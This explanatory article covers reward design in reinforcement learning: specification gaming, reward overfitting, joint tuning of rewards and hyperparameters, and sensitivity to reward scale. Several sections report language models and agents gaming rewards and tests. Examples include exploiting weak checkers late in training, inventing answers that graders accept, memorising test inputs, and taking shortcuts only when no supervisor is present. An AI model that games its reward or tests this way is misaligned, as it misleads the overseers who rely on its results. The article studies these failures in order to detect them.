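The true reward fell in only about half of the nine cases, and the researchers wrote the flawed rewards on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often real designers make such mistakes. But it is a good reason not to assume that a reward that worked on a small network will also work on a large one.

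### Gaming that appears late in training

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, which a program or a second model scores, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a model trained against a weak checker while a stricter one, not used in training, graded the same answers. The share of answers that passed the weak checker rose to 86%, while the share that passed the strict one peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Outright exploits became common only in the last sixty steps, after a period in which the model gave answers that satisfied the weak checker and partly satisfied the strict one. A designer who stopped at step 100 would have seen a rising reward, a strict pass rate near its peak and little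 sign of gaming.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a similar failure in a language model that answers questions by searching. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms. One measured how well the answer matched the correct one, one rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved passages, and three penalised heavy searching, repeated queries and malformed commands. Between about step 500 and step 1,000, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training score rose to about 0.50. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum length, suspecting that answers were being cut off, but training collapsed the same way at step 1,416. This is one practitioner's self-published account, but its figures show accuracy falling long before anything looked wrong in the reward.

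*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a change that came later in training. The model had to reason about two research ideas and pick the better one, and it received reward for the right answer in the right format. Shortly before step 24,000, its responses grew very long and the reward dropped. The responses then shrank to nine tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the reward recovered. The model had stopped reasoning and gave only the answer. Whether this is gaming depends on the task metric. Nothing has gone wrong if the designer wants only correct picks, but if she also wants reasons, the reward failed to require them. A tuning run of 20,000 steps would have ended before the change occurred.

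*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same divergence, which it calls a scissor curve, in models that handle both images and text. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the gap between the trained reward and the true reward grew predictably with the strength of optimisation.

Even a small unintended reward term can dominate what a model learns. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added half a standard deviation of reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited the bonus sooner than those that didn't, but both eventually exploited it almost as much as possible.

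### Do better models game more?

Reinforcement learning seems to increase gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of openly available models before and after training that used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. They tested each model in eight settings that offered a way to cheat. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty and the grader checked only the format of the answers. Inventing an answer for that task counted as gaming.

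The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) similarly compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives their reward hacking rates as 0.6% and 13.9%, and warns that these come from one model family and one set of tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reward hacking carried over to programming problems outside the training task, where one coding model's rate rose from 4% to 41% after it imitated synthetic examples and then trained by reinforcement learning.

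The evidence on model size is less consistent. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In one world, the agent lost points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor was present. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10 in two of its three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although its training stopped early because the budget ran out. The larger model had the higher hidden score, but the gap between visible reward and hidden score was about 15 points for both models.

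In another world, a boat race, models of every size learned to step back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. The two larger sizes earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure to explore, because the models found this behavior at once and never tried a lap. Another possible reason, based on their figures, is that laps earned little more visible reward than stepping back and forth. A much larger model that they tested without this training completed laps and earned a visible reward of only 24, with a hidden score of 48, though this comparison holds only if the episodes were of similar length. Finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts to explore, longer histories and a bonus for randomness did not fix the failures they were tried on.

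*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden test scores, but the gap never vanished, and it often grew as the agents spent more steps revising their code.

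This contradicts Pan and colleagues less directly than it may seem. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but an agent too weak to make the parts of a large program work together will also have a gap. Some cases were plainly exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But a falling gap may show only that models are getting better at programming, not that they are less prone to exploit the tests.

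*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. A designer therefore can't rely on published results about how prone a model is to gaming, and has to test her own reward with her own agent.

### The check, step by step

1. **Plot the task metric beside the reward.** Measure it at regular intervals on episodes kept out of training, and don't add it to the reward. If the reward rises while the metric stalls or falls, stop and find out why.

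2. **Watch whole episodes.** Include some chosen at random, because the highest-scoring ones may not be typical. A good metric can also mislead. In a grid world that Çağatan and Zhao used to test whether a model would resist being switched off, one model scored very well because it mistook the off-switch for an item to collect. With language models, read the reasoning too. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, reasoning about the exploit appeared roughly sixty steps before the exploit became common.

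3. **Train for longer than during tuning.** Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically give the final agent more training than the agents they used to tune the reward. The longest run then takes place under a reward that nobody has examined at that length. At least one test run should go past the planned end of training, and it should use the final network size.

4. **Rescore a suspect episode with the bad behaviour removed.** Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the episode as it happened, then the return of the same episode changed as little as possible to take out the fault. If the worse episode earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. With the docking robot's time penalty at 0.05, bumping the chair earned more than the clean route, so the reward was to blame. At 0.01 the clean route earns more, so a robot that still bumps the chair has not learned well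 enough, and changing the reward would be the wrong repair. It is worth doing the sum both without discounting and at the γ used in training.

5. **Repeat all of this after every change of constant.** A change of γ counts, and so does a new term.

The fifth step is slow because each repeat requires another long run. A designer who can't do those runs can at least redo the arithmetic in step 4 for every bad behaviour she has already seen. This takes minutes and lets her detect old loopholes that a new constant has reopened, though not new ones.

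### What a patch fixes and what it leaves

Suppose the designer trains the boat with no discounting and a bonus of 500. She sees it circling, raises the bonus to 2,500 and trains again. The boat now finishes every race, so the obvious failure is gone.

But if the finish is always 50 steps away, the boat can circle for 950 steps and then go to it. That earns 1,900 from targets plus the 2,500 bonus, for a total of 4,400, while going straight there earns only the bonus. The finish rate is 100%, but the boat takes 20 times as long as it should. Raising the bonus further won't help, because the boat gets it either way. The designer would need to make a different change, such as rewarding each target only once or subtracting more than 2 from the reward at each step.

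Trial and error tends to leave problems that are hard to notice, because the designer fixes the ones she sees. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they reviewed, and suggest that trial and error had already caught them. They did find a subtle one in a racing game, where the reward for keeping to the centre of the track stopped the cars from taking the best line. This limited how well the cars could do, but they still raced well enough that nobody would call it a failure.

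Each new reward term also gives the agent something else to exploit, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes of shaping rewards. A time penalty, for example, can make failing early score better than continuing. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's worlds, the agent lost 1 point per step, and reaching either the goal or the water ended the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water because they lost fewer points that way than by wandering without finding the goal.

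Verma argues that changing the weights only moves an exploit around, and that the form of the reward has to change. His solution was a gate. If f is the answer's score for correctness, from 0 to 1, and A is the sum of the other four terms, the reward becomes:

reward = f + f × σ(f) × A

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at f = 0 to 0.73 at f = 1. A completely wrong answer now gets no reward for good search habits. Verma reports that the gaming stopped and that a version without the gate did worse, although several of his tests of the individual terms were unfinished. The gate also multiplies the penalties, so a completely wrong answer is not penalized however many searches the model made.

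Counting targets only in races that the boat finished wouldn't fix the boat example, because circling for 950 steps and then finishing would still earn 4,400. Gating a reward this way removes the reward for failing at the task, but an agent can still earn it by completing the task in a way the designer didn't want.

Patching can work better if it continues throughout training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model periodically read the responses produced during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage. A second model applied the penalties to every response. In counselling and creative writing, training on the original reward alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better results.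 The method depends on the first model recognising a habit as bad, and subtle habits may be the hardest to recognise. For example, in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, the reasoning models used fewer bullet lists than the others and did not necessarily write longer answers, but they used more bait to keep the user engaged.

A reader who sees only the final reward doesn't learn this history. Say the boat's designer adds a time penalty of 3 per step, which makes going straight to the finish the best policy both without discounting and at γ = 0.99. She publishes the reward and the 100% finish rate, but doesn't mention the circling. If someone reuses her reward at γ = 0.9, discounting again shrinks the bonus to almost nothing, so the boat goes back to circling, and that person has no reason to check for it.

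If a designer doesn't report her patches, readers also can't tell how many exploits she found or what she looked for. If she closed six, a reader might reasonably suspect a seventh, especially with a stronger agent or a longer run. "No gaming observed" could mean that she watched hundreds of episodes or only glanced at the learning curve. *EvalSafetyGap* says that a defensible report should state what counts as one case, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers decided that something was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted once they closed the loophole.

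## Tuning a reward by trial and error

A designer patches a reward after watching a particular agent learn from it, so the reward gradually comes to suit that agent's algorithm, learning rate and discount factor, and it may suit other agents less well. Booth and colleagues, whose survey found that most practitioners design rewards by trial and error, ran two studies of this problem. In one they trained agents on thousands of rewards, and in the other they watched 30 people design their own.

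### A small world with four reward constants

Both studies used Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld in which Muslimani and colleagues later tested the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Food lies in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves between them. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric, M, is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

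The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so it has four constants, written [a, b, c, d]:

| Constant | State | Value in the task metric |
|---|---|---|
| a | Hungry and thirsty | 0 |
| b | Hungry, not thirsty | 0 |
| c | Not hungry, thirsty | 1 |
| d | Neither | 1 |

A designer can use the metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], as the reward, or she can shape the reward, for example by raising b so that the agent gets some reward for having drunk.

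### What reward overfitting means

Booth and colleagues borrow the idea of overfitting from ordinary machine learning, where a model can fit its training data closely and do badly on new data. Here the reward function takes the place of the model, and learning contexts take the place of the data. Let D be a range of learning contexts and D₁ the few in which the designer did her tuning. A reward r₁ overfits D₁ if some other reward r₂ exists for which:

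E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

E[M | r, D] is the average task metric of the policies that agents learn from reward r in the contexts D. Reward r₁ performs better than r₂ in the contexts where the designer tuned r₁, but worse over the wider range of contexts.

The definition doesn't say how large the loss has to be, so a reward can overfit and still be usable. A reward can also overfit even if it encodes the task correctly, because the comparison depends on the policies agents learn, which may be much worse than the best policy. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that treating contexts as random samples is a simplification. A designer who has just tried a reward with PPO will probably try it next with PPO at another learning rate.

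### Ranking thousands of rewards

For the first study, they let each constant take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and discarded rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 of the 6,561 combinations. The filter as printed would leave only 3,996, so the one they ran must have been looser. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores a value for every action in every state. Each agent's score was the number of steps it spent fed over all 2,000 training episodes, so a reward did well only if agents learned from it quickly.

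They repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates and compared the resulting rankings of the rewards. They also compared four algorithms: PPO, A2C (a relative of PPO), DDQN (a variant of DQN) and Q-learning. Training neural networks on thousands of rewards would have taken too long, so for this comparison they used 107 rewards that participants in the second study had written and that encoded the task in its easier layouts. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau-b, the formula behind the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

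| What changed | Rewards ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.12 means that two rankings put 56% of pairs in the same order, and 0.04 means 52%, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing which of two rewards worked better with one setting therefore barely helped predict which would work better with another setting.

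Some reward functions performed very differently when the algorithm or discount factor changed. With [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents averaged 46 fed steps per episode, while A2C agents averaged about one fed step every 47 episodes. This was an extreme case among many, and in 30 more runs the gap shrank to roughly 28 steps per episode against 3. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 47 fed steps per episode at γ = 0.8 and about 6 at γ = 0.99, over 1,000 runs.

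The best rewards usually changed with the setting too, but several were surprisingly simple. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was [0, 0, 1, 1], the task metric itself. For Q-learning at γ = 0.99, the best of the 5,196 rewards was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the metric multiplied by 0.55 with 0.05 subtracted. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so this reward ranks policies exactly as the metric does. At γ = 0.5, the best was [−1, −1, 0, 1], which adds shaping by giving extra reward when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty.

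The near-zero correlations are hard to interpret. Changing γ also changes the task, which explains part of the reshuffling. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the task, so its correlation of 0.11 is cleaner evidence of overfitting to the learner. Noise also lowers every correlation, because each reward's score is an average of only ten runs. Comparing two rankings made with identical settings and fresh seeds would show how much, but the table of correlations doesn't include that comparison. For the 107 rewards, sampling error alone is about 0.13 either way, so the true correlation could easily be weakly positive even when the measured one is near zero. Many of the 5,196 rewards are ones no designer would consider. The 107 are closer to real practice, but they produced mostly the same result.

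### Thirty people with an hour each

The participants in the second study were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four US research universities. They qualified as experts if they had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters while thinking aloud, and had to train at least three agents. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a 6×6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4×4 grid.

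Every available algorithm could learn from the reward [0, 0, 1, 1], so shaping was unnecessary, but 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two people kept their first.

To check the submitted rewards, Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each one, using the participant's own discount factor, and compared its task score with that of the best policy under the metric. This tests the reward itself, separately from whether an agent can learn from it. They repeated the check for all 12 placements of food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were close together, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

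Passing in all 12 layouts was a demanding test. The layout changed whenever a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained four agents saw at most four layouts. But the participants knew that the reward had to work in every layout, and they could have checked on paper whether it did.

### An agent that never stops drinking

The most common cause of failure was scoring how good each state is and forgetting that the agent adds up the scores. Participant P25, for example, submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. P25 gave −1 to being both hungry and thirsty, as the worst state, and 1 to being neither, as the best. Being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35, because thirst seemed worse than hunger. These scores seem fairly reasonable as judgements about single moments, but according to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink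 forever.

A rough calculation shows why. Put the agent at the water on the 4×4 grid, hungry but not thirsty, and assume that it never gets thirsty while it keeps drinking. Staying there earns 0.3 per step. The alternative is a trip to the food, 9 steps away in the worst layout. Suppose the agent is lucky and doesn't become thirsty on the way. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 while walking. It then eats for ten steps on average before thirst returns, nine of them worth 1 and the last worth −0.35, for a total of 8.65. Now it is thirsty and can't eat, so it walks 9 steps back at −1 each:

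2.7 + 8.65 − 9 = 2.35

Drinking for the same 28 steps would have earned 8.4. The agent also has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. Counting the trips it has to abandon, an agent that keeps trying to eat averages about −0.08 per step.

The same sums for other rewards, again for a lucky trip, come out as follows:

| Reward | Food 3 steps away: trip | Staying | Food 9 steps away: trip | Staying |
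|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric [0, 0, 1, 1] | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| P25 [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 6.55 | 4.8 | 2.35 | 8.4 |
| P23 [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 10.85 | 8 | 13.55 | 14 |

Even when the food is only 3 steps away, P25's reward seems to favour eating slightly. Counting unlucky trips, eating averages about 0.32 per step and drinking 0.30, which is close enough for small details of timing to decide which earns more.

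Changing the 0.3 to 0 wouldn't repair P25's reward, because the walk back would still subtract 9. The lucky trip to the far corner would then earn −0.35, and staying would earn 0. Participant P5 noticed this effect in another reward and remarked that the agent would avoid the food because of the penalty on its way back to the water. Giving both hungry states the same value, as the metric does, repairs P25's reward. With [−1, −1, −0.35, 1], the lucky trip earns −9.35 and staying earns −28.

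Of the 30 participants, 83% gave an explanation like P25's, and 30% mentioned at some point that rewards accumulate. P23, one of those who mentioned accumulation, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. P23's final reward nevertheless gave that state 0.5. Booth and colleagues found that this reward works when the food is near but fails when it is far, as the table suggests.

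Language models also write rewards that an agent can collect without completing the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a model-written reward that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward in a small grid task. The agent walked in circles to collect it and succeeded about 5% of the time.

### What the overfitting count measures

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting in the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked at least in the easier layouts. They trained new agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a final reward as overfitted if an earlier one beat it by more than 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with any of the three algorithms. By this count, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfitted.

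P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave DDQN agents about 28 fed steps per episode, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave them 0.2. The two rewards have a similar shape and differ mainly in scale, with the second about 100 times larger. The larger reward may well have suited the learning rate P20 was using but been too large for the standard one.

The 68% is a weaker result than the 53%. The researchers chose the threshold, which equals 4 fed steps per 200-step episode. They compared a typical final reward with about three alternatives under each of three algorithms, so it could do worse in any of about nine comparisons. The test also covers only the second half of the definition. It leaves out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it doesn't establish that the final reward was better there. Some of the 15 may simply have submitted a worse reward than one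 they had already tried.

Both percentages come from one small gridworld with a known task metric, which many real projects lack. Almost all the participants were students working under a time limit for a small bonus. A professional team with weeks to work would presumably test more layouts, but it would also have to set more than four constants, which leaves more room for error.

### Comparisons that reuse a tuned reward

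Overfitting matters most when someone uses a tuned reward to compare two methods. In an ablation, a researcher removes one component of an algorithm to see how much it contributes. Suppose she has spent weeks tuning the docking robot's reward with the component switched on. These success rates are invented:

| | Reward tuned with the component on | Reward tuned with it off |
|---|---|---|
| Component on | 90% | 80% |
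| Component off | 70% | 88% |

If she runs only the first column, as is done in most ablations, the component appears to add 20 percentage points. When each version gets the reward that suits it, the component adds 2 points. Booth and colleagues make this argument without measuring how often such ablations have misled anyone, so it is a reason to doubt the size of an ablation's effect but doesn't show that any particular published effect is false.

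Tuning a benchmark's reward can also bias comparisons between algorithms. If the benchmark's makers adjusted the reward until PPO worked, the benchmark may favour PPO over newer algorithms. The comparison is even less reliable if researchers also use the tuned reward to score the agents. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from Wipe, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm cleans a table. One tuning method produced agents with a median task score of 136, against 132 for another, but on the benchmark's default reward the first method scored 127 and the second 134. Under the default reward, an arm could earn more by keeping its sponge on the table until the episode ended than by cleaning the table quickly and finishing.

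Booth and colleagues recommend defining one fixed reward that specifies the task and a second that the designer can tune freely as a setting of the learner. It follows that a fair comparison should tune a separate reward for each algorithm, with the same tuning budget, and then score the algorithms by the fixed reward on seeds not used for tuning.

### Searching for rewards and hyperparameters together

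If the best reward depends on the hyperparameters and vice versa, tuning them in turn may get stuck at a poor combination. Dierkes and colleagues first checked how strong this dependence is by training PPO agents on Lunar Lander, varying one hyperparameter and one reward weight at a time over a grid with 100 values of each. The best weight for distance to the landing pad changed a great deal with the hyperparameters, the best weight for speed changed less, and the best weight for tilting hardly changed at all. In some parts of the grid, a small change in a weight took the agent abruptly from success to failure, and the weight at which this happened depended on the hyperparameter.

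They then automated the whole search. An outer program picks a complete configuration, including the reward weights, and an inner program trains an agent with it. The outer program scores the trained policy by the task metric, which the agent never receives, and uses the score to pick the next configuration. The search method, DEHB, creates new candidates by recombining good ones. It saves time by training most configurations for only a ninth of the full length, promising ones for a third, and the best of those for the full length.

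There were four tasks: landing Lunar Lander quickly, making a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid walk as far as possible, and Wipe. The search covered seven hyperparameters for PPO and four for SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, together with three to seven reward weights. Every configuration's score was an average over three seeds. The researchers ran each search five times and retrained each winner on ten new seeds. The medians were:

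| Task and algorithm | Tune reward only | Tune hyperparameters only | Tune both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, PPO (lower is better) | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC (lower is better) | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Ant, SAC | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,199 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 108 | 132 | 136 |

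Tuning both the reward and the hyperparameters was best, or statistically tied for best, in six of the seven cases, and it did only slightly worse in the seventh, Ant with PPO. The biggest gains came on the humanoid, where the default configuration scored 3,273 with SAC. No single row of the table predicts whether the reward or the hyperparameters need more work, which is a practical reason to search both. The significance tests use only five searches per method and exclude outliers, so differences of a few per cent, like the one on Wipe, are less certain.

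A version of the search that picked reward weights at random while DEHB tuned the hyperparameters performed almost as well. It scored 5,913 on the humanoid with SAC, statistically no different from 6,033, and 134 on Wipe. Much of the benefit seems to come from varying the weights at all.

Dierkes and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the task score from its average, so that the search would favour consistent policies. On the humanoid with SAC, this cut the variation from 12% of the score to 1%, and the median rose slightly, but it didn't help on Wipe.

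The paper describes the extra computation for joint tuning as minor, but only relative to tuning the reward or the hyperparameters alone. Each search used as much training as 133 full PPO runs or 80 full SAC runs, and one search on Wipe took roughly 120 hours on about 32 processor cores. The joint search usually matched the best of the separate searches after about a third of the steps. For a designer who would otherwise have tried 15 configurations by hand, the search is a large increase in computation.

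The method also needs a task metric that a program can compute, and the designer has to supply a range for each weight. Here each range went from zero to the next power of ten above the default, so the search relied on a rough prior estimate of each weight's size.

A joint search tunes the reward for one algorithm, and Dierkes and colleagues warn that the winning weights and hyperparameters should be used together. They did not test whether a reward from a PPO search works for SAC, but their winning weights give some reason to think it might. On the humanoid, the default reward gives staying upright four times the weight of distance walked. The best PPO configuration gave distance 3.3 times the weight of staying upright, and the best SAC configuration gave it 2.5 times. Both searches had moved the reward towards the task metric, distance. Such an improvement should carry over to other algorithms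 better than one that exploits a quirk of the learner.

This study seems to have no direct successor yet. In related work, *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) trained agents to control a two-jointed arm with reward weights of 1 and 5, then estimated how agents would behave at weights of 2, 3 and 4 without training any. Its full method scored −6.09 on average and the simplest alternative −6.71, where higher is better. This could reduce the training needed to explore one weight, but it doesn't choose the weight or search the hyperparameters along with it.

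### When the exact weights hardly matter

Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They trained over 500 policies for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, which had to point at targets, follow them, press buttons, type and drive a toy car with a joystick. Their reward had three parts:

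reward = w₁ × (task completed) − w₂ × (distance to target) − w₃ × (effort)

In the main test, the arm had four seconds to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. With no effort term, every completion bonus that Selder and colleagues tried between 0.5 and 100 gave a 100% success rate. The distance weight also made little difference. Selder and colleagues say the distance weights spanned three orders of magnitude, but the values they list run from 0.1 to 10, a factor of 100. They conclude that designers don't need to find one precise set of weights.

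The choice of terms mattered far more than their weights. Without the distance term the arm flailed, and without the bonus it touched buttons from the side and never pressed them. Either way it succeeded less than 25% of the time. The weights began to matter once the reward included effort, which conflicts with the other two terms. With some measures of effort, a weight above 10 left the arm unable to do the task or barely moving. An earlier study by the same group, *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), found that the effort weight could determine success or failure.

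This conflicts with Booth and colleagues' results less than it appears to, partly because the two groups measured different things. Selder and colleagues tested the arm after training had levelled off. Booth and colleagues added up the score during training, so a reward that led to slow learning ranked low even if its agents eventually performed well. The arm also learned more slowly with some rewards. Its performance levelled off after 12 million steps with a bonus of 8, but only after 24 million with a bonus of 100. Rank correlations also don't reflect the size of differences. If 50 rewards all work similarly well, noise will shuffle their order from one setting to the next, and the correlation will be near zero.

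The rewards also differed. Selder and colleagues fixed the sign of every term in advance, always rewarding the arm for finishing and penalizing it for distance. Many of the gridworld rewards rewarded the agent for the wrong state or penalized it for the right one. In the button task, the arm got the bonus once per press and the next trial then began, so it couldn't collect the bonus repeatedly by waiting. When the arm had to follow a moving target, it could earn the bonus at every step, and a bonus of 8 made it less accurate than a bonus of 1 or less.

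Selder and colleagues also didn't vary the algorithm or its hyperparameters to see whether the safe range of weights moved. Their evidence shows only that a sensibly built reward can tolerate large changes in its weights within one learning context. Dierkes and colleagues found that the edges of the safe range shifted in Lunar Lander, which suggests that a range that is safe in one context might not be safe in another. Checking this for the arm would be slow. One policy takes 12 to 72 hours to train, so a joint search of 80 full runs would take 40 to 240 days if the runs went one after another.

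## Measuring how much a result depends on its settings

A designer whose robot works still doesn't know how much its success depends on the exact settings she chose, or whether they would work in another room. Researchers have developed ways to measure this dependence. The overall scale of the reward is a good setting to start with, because in theory it shouldn't affect the result.

### What a factor of ten does to a learner

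Suppose the robot's designer had started with constants a tenth as large: 0.1 per metre, 1 for docking, 0.5 for a collision and 0.001 per step. The clean route would earn 1.4 and the bumping route 1.1. Multiplying everything by 10 gives the familiar 14 and 11. The ranking stays the same, but the learning algorithm's calculations use the size of the rewards as well as their order.

Most algorithms train a value network, which predicts the return the agent can expect from each state. A new network outputs numbers near zero, so its squared error starts at about 2 if the true return is 1.4 and about 196 if it is 14. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the weights, is 10 times larger in the second case. This would not be a problem in a network with one layer, because the weights also need to change 10 times as much. In a deeper network, the gradient for the early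 layers is also multiplied by the later layers' weights. It can end up 100 times larger once those weights have grown, and a learning rate that used to work may make training unstable. Adam, a very common optimiser, compensates for large gradients by keeping its steps about the same size, but the network may then need many more steps to reach 14.

Some algorithms clip each reward to between −1 and 1. With the small constants, clipping changes almost nothing. With the large ones, docking gives 1 instead of 10 and a collision gives −1 instead of −5, while the small rewards for progress keep their full value. The clean route then earns about 5.0 and the bumping route 5.9, so the best policy bumps the chair. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), an agent with clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. The paper proposes leaving the rewards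 unclipped and continually rescaling the value network's targets. The rescaling has to adapt because returns change as the policy improves. The docking robot's return, for example, might start at −20, for a trial spent going nowhere, and finish at 14.

Many algorithms also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting unpredictably so that it keeps exploring. A coefficient called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) points out that the amount of exploration depends on the ratio of the temperature to the reward scale. Suppose the robot picks one of its two routes at the start of each trial, and the temperature is 0.3. The policy with the highest total of return and bonus picks each route with a probability proportional to e^(return/0.3). With returns of 1.4 and 1.1, it takes the clean route 73%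 of the time. If the rewards are multiplied by ten, the returns become 14 and 11, and it takes the clean route 99.995% of the time. The robot has practically stopped exploring, although the temperature hasn't changed. If its early estimates had favoured the wrong route, it might have stuck with that one.

SAC includes an entropy bonus in its objective, so people who used the original version had to tune the reward scale for each environment. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, needed a reward scale roughly 100 times larger than the benchmark tasks did. In the paper's solution, the designer chooses a target entropy and the algorithm adjusts the temperature, which is the weight on the bonus, to meet it.

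### Ten identical runs that looked like two algorithms

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made such problems widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They took four algorithms for controlling simulated bodies (TRPO, DDPG, PPO and ACKTR), changed one thing at a time and usually trained each version with five seeds. Most of the tests used HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, a single leg that has to hop without falling.

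Researchers who used DDPG often multiplied the rewards by 0.1. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01. The effect of the multiplier depended on the environment and on whether the network normalised the values passing through its layers, so no single multiplier was reliable in every setting.

Changes that a paper might not even mention also had large effects:

| What changed | Algorithm and task | Score before | Score after |
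|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network, from layers of 64 and 64 units to 400 and 300 | PPO, Hopper | 2,790 | 61 |
| The same | PPO, HalfCheetah | 2,201 | −1,180 |
| The same | DDPG, HalfCheetah | 4,198 | 5,579 |
| Code, from the original TRPO program to OpenAI's Baselines version | TRPO, HalfCheetah | 1,939 | 205 |

The larger network made PPO perform much worse but helped DDPG. Henderson and colleagues found that PPO's updates moved the policy about 34 times as far with the larger network, so the learning rate or the clipping range probably needed to change too. The two TRPO programs ran with the same hyperparameters, and a third program scored 834. The programs differed in details such as the optimiser for the value function.

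The best-performing algorithm could also depend on the task. DDPG had the highest average of the four algorithms on HalfCheetah and the lowest on the other three tasks.

In the best-known experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a t-test, averaged over training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

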